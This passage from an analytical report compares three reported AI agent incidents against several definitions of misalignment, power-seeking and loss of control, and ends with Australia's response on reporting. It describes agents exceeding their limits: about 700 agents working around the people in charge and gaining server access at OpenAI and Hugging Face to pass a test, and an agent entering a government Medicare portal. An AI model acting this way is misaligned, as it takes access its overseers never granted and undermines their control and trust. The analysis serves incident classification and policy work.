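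| Plausible worst harm | A leak of confidential or dangerous research | Tampering with models and data that others download | Exposure of personal data on a more sensitive site |
| Recoverability | OpenAI closed the post but couldn't withdraw the idea | Uncertain | No evidence of continuing access, but slow detection |
| Power gained | Temporary outside access | Access to servers at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Access to one government portal |
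| Systems involved | One agent | About 700 agents, two models, one owner | One agent |

The entries for plausible worst harm are judgements about what similar behaviour could do, and another rater might reasonably choose different ones. The next table shows which definitions would count each event:

| Definition | GitHub | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the developer or user did not want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
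| Failure to try to do what the operator wants | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| OECD incident | Probably not | Yes | Only if unauthorised access is itself a harm |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Doubtful | Yes, as a means to a passing score | Arguable |
| Loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse | No | Not on the known facts | No |
| Harm above California's catastrophe threshold | No | Not on the known facts | No |

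The Medicare case is the hardest for Christiano's definition because the agent may have been trying to give its user exactly what they asked for. But an assistant who breaks into an office to fetch a figure for their employer has ignored something the employer obviously cares about, so good intentions towards the task aren't enough. A rater would need to find out whether the agent knew that its user would object.

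The Hugging Face incident is the only clear case of power-seeking, but even there the agents apparently sought access in order to pass a test. The incident also doesn't fit neatly into Gruetzemacher's division between accidental and adversarial loss of control. He lists unplanned coordination among many agents as accidental, yet these agents intentionally worked around the people in charge. The label matters because he recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents and gradually stronger measures against adversaries. An investigator who had to choose one label would leave out either the unplanned coordination or the intent.

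Using a legal definition would change the label. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the Medicare access as breaking no current law. It also reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested that claim.

In November, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a review of the case, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) points out that the government's statement doesn't explain when a model counts as out of control. If the new rules used the 2026 definition of loss of control, companies wouldn't have to report the Medicare case that prompted them. A duty to report any unauthorised access by an agent would cover that case, whatever the agent's goal and however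 little damage it did.
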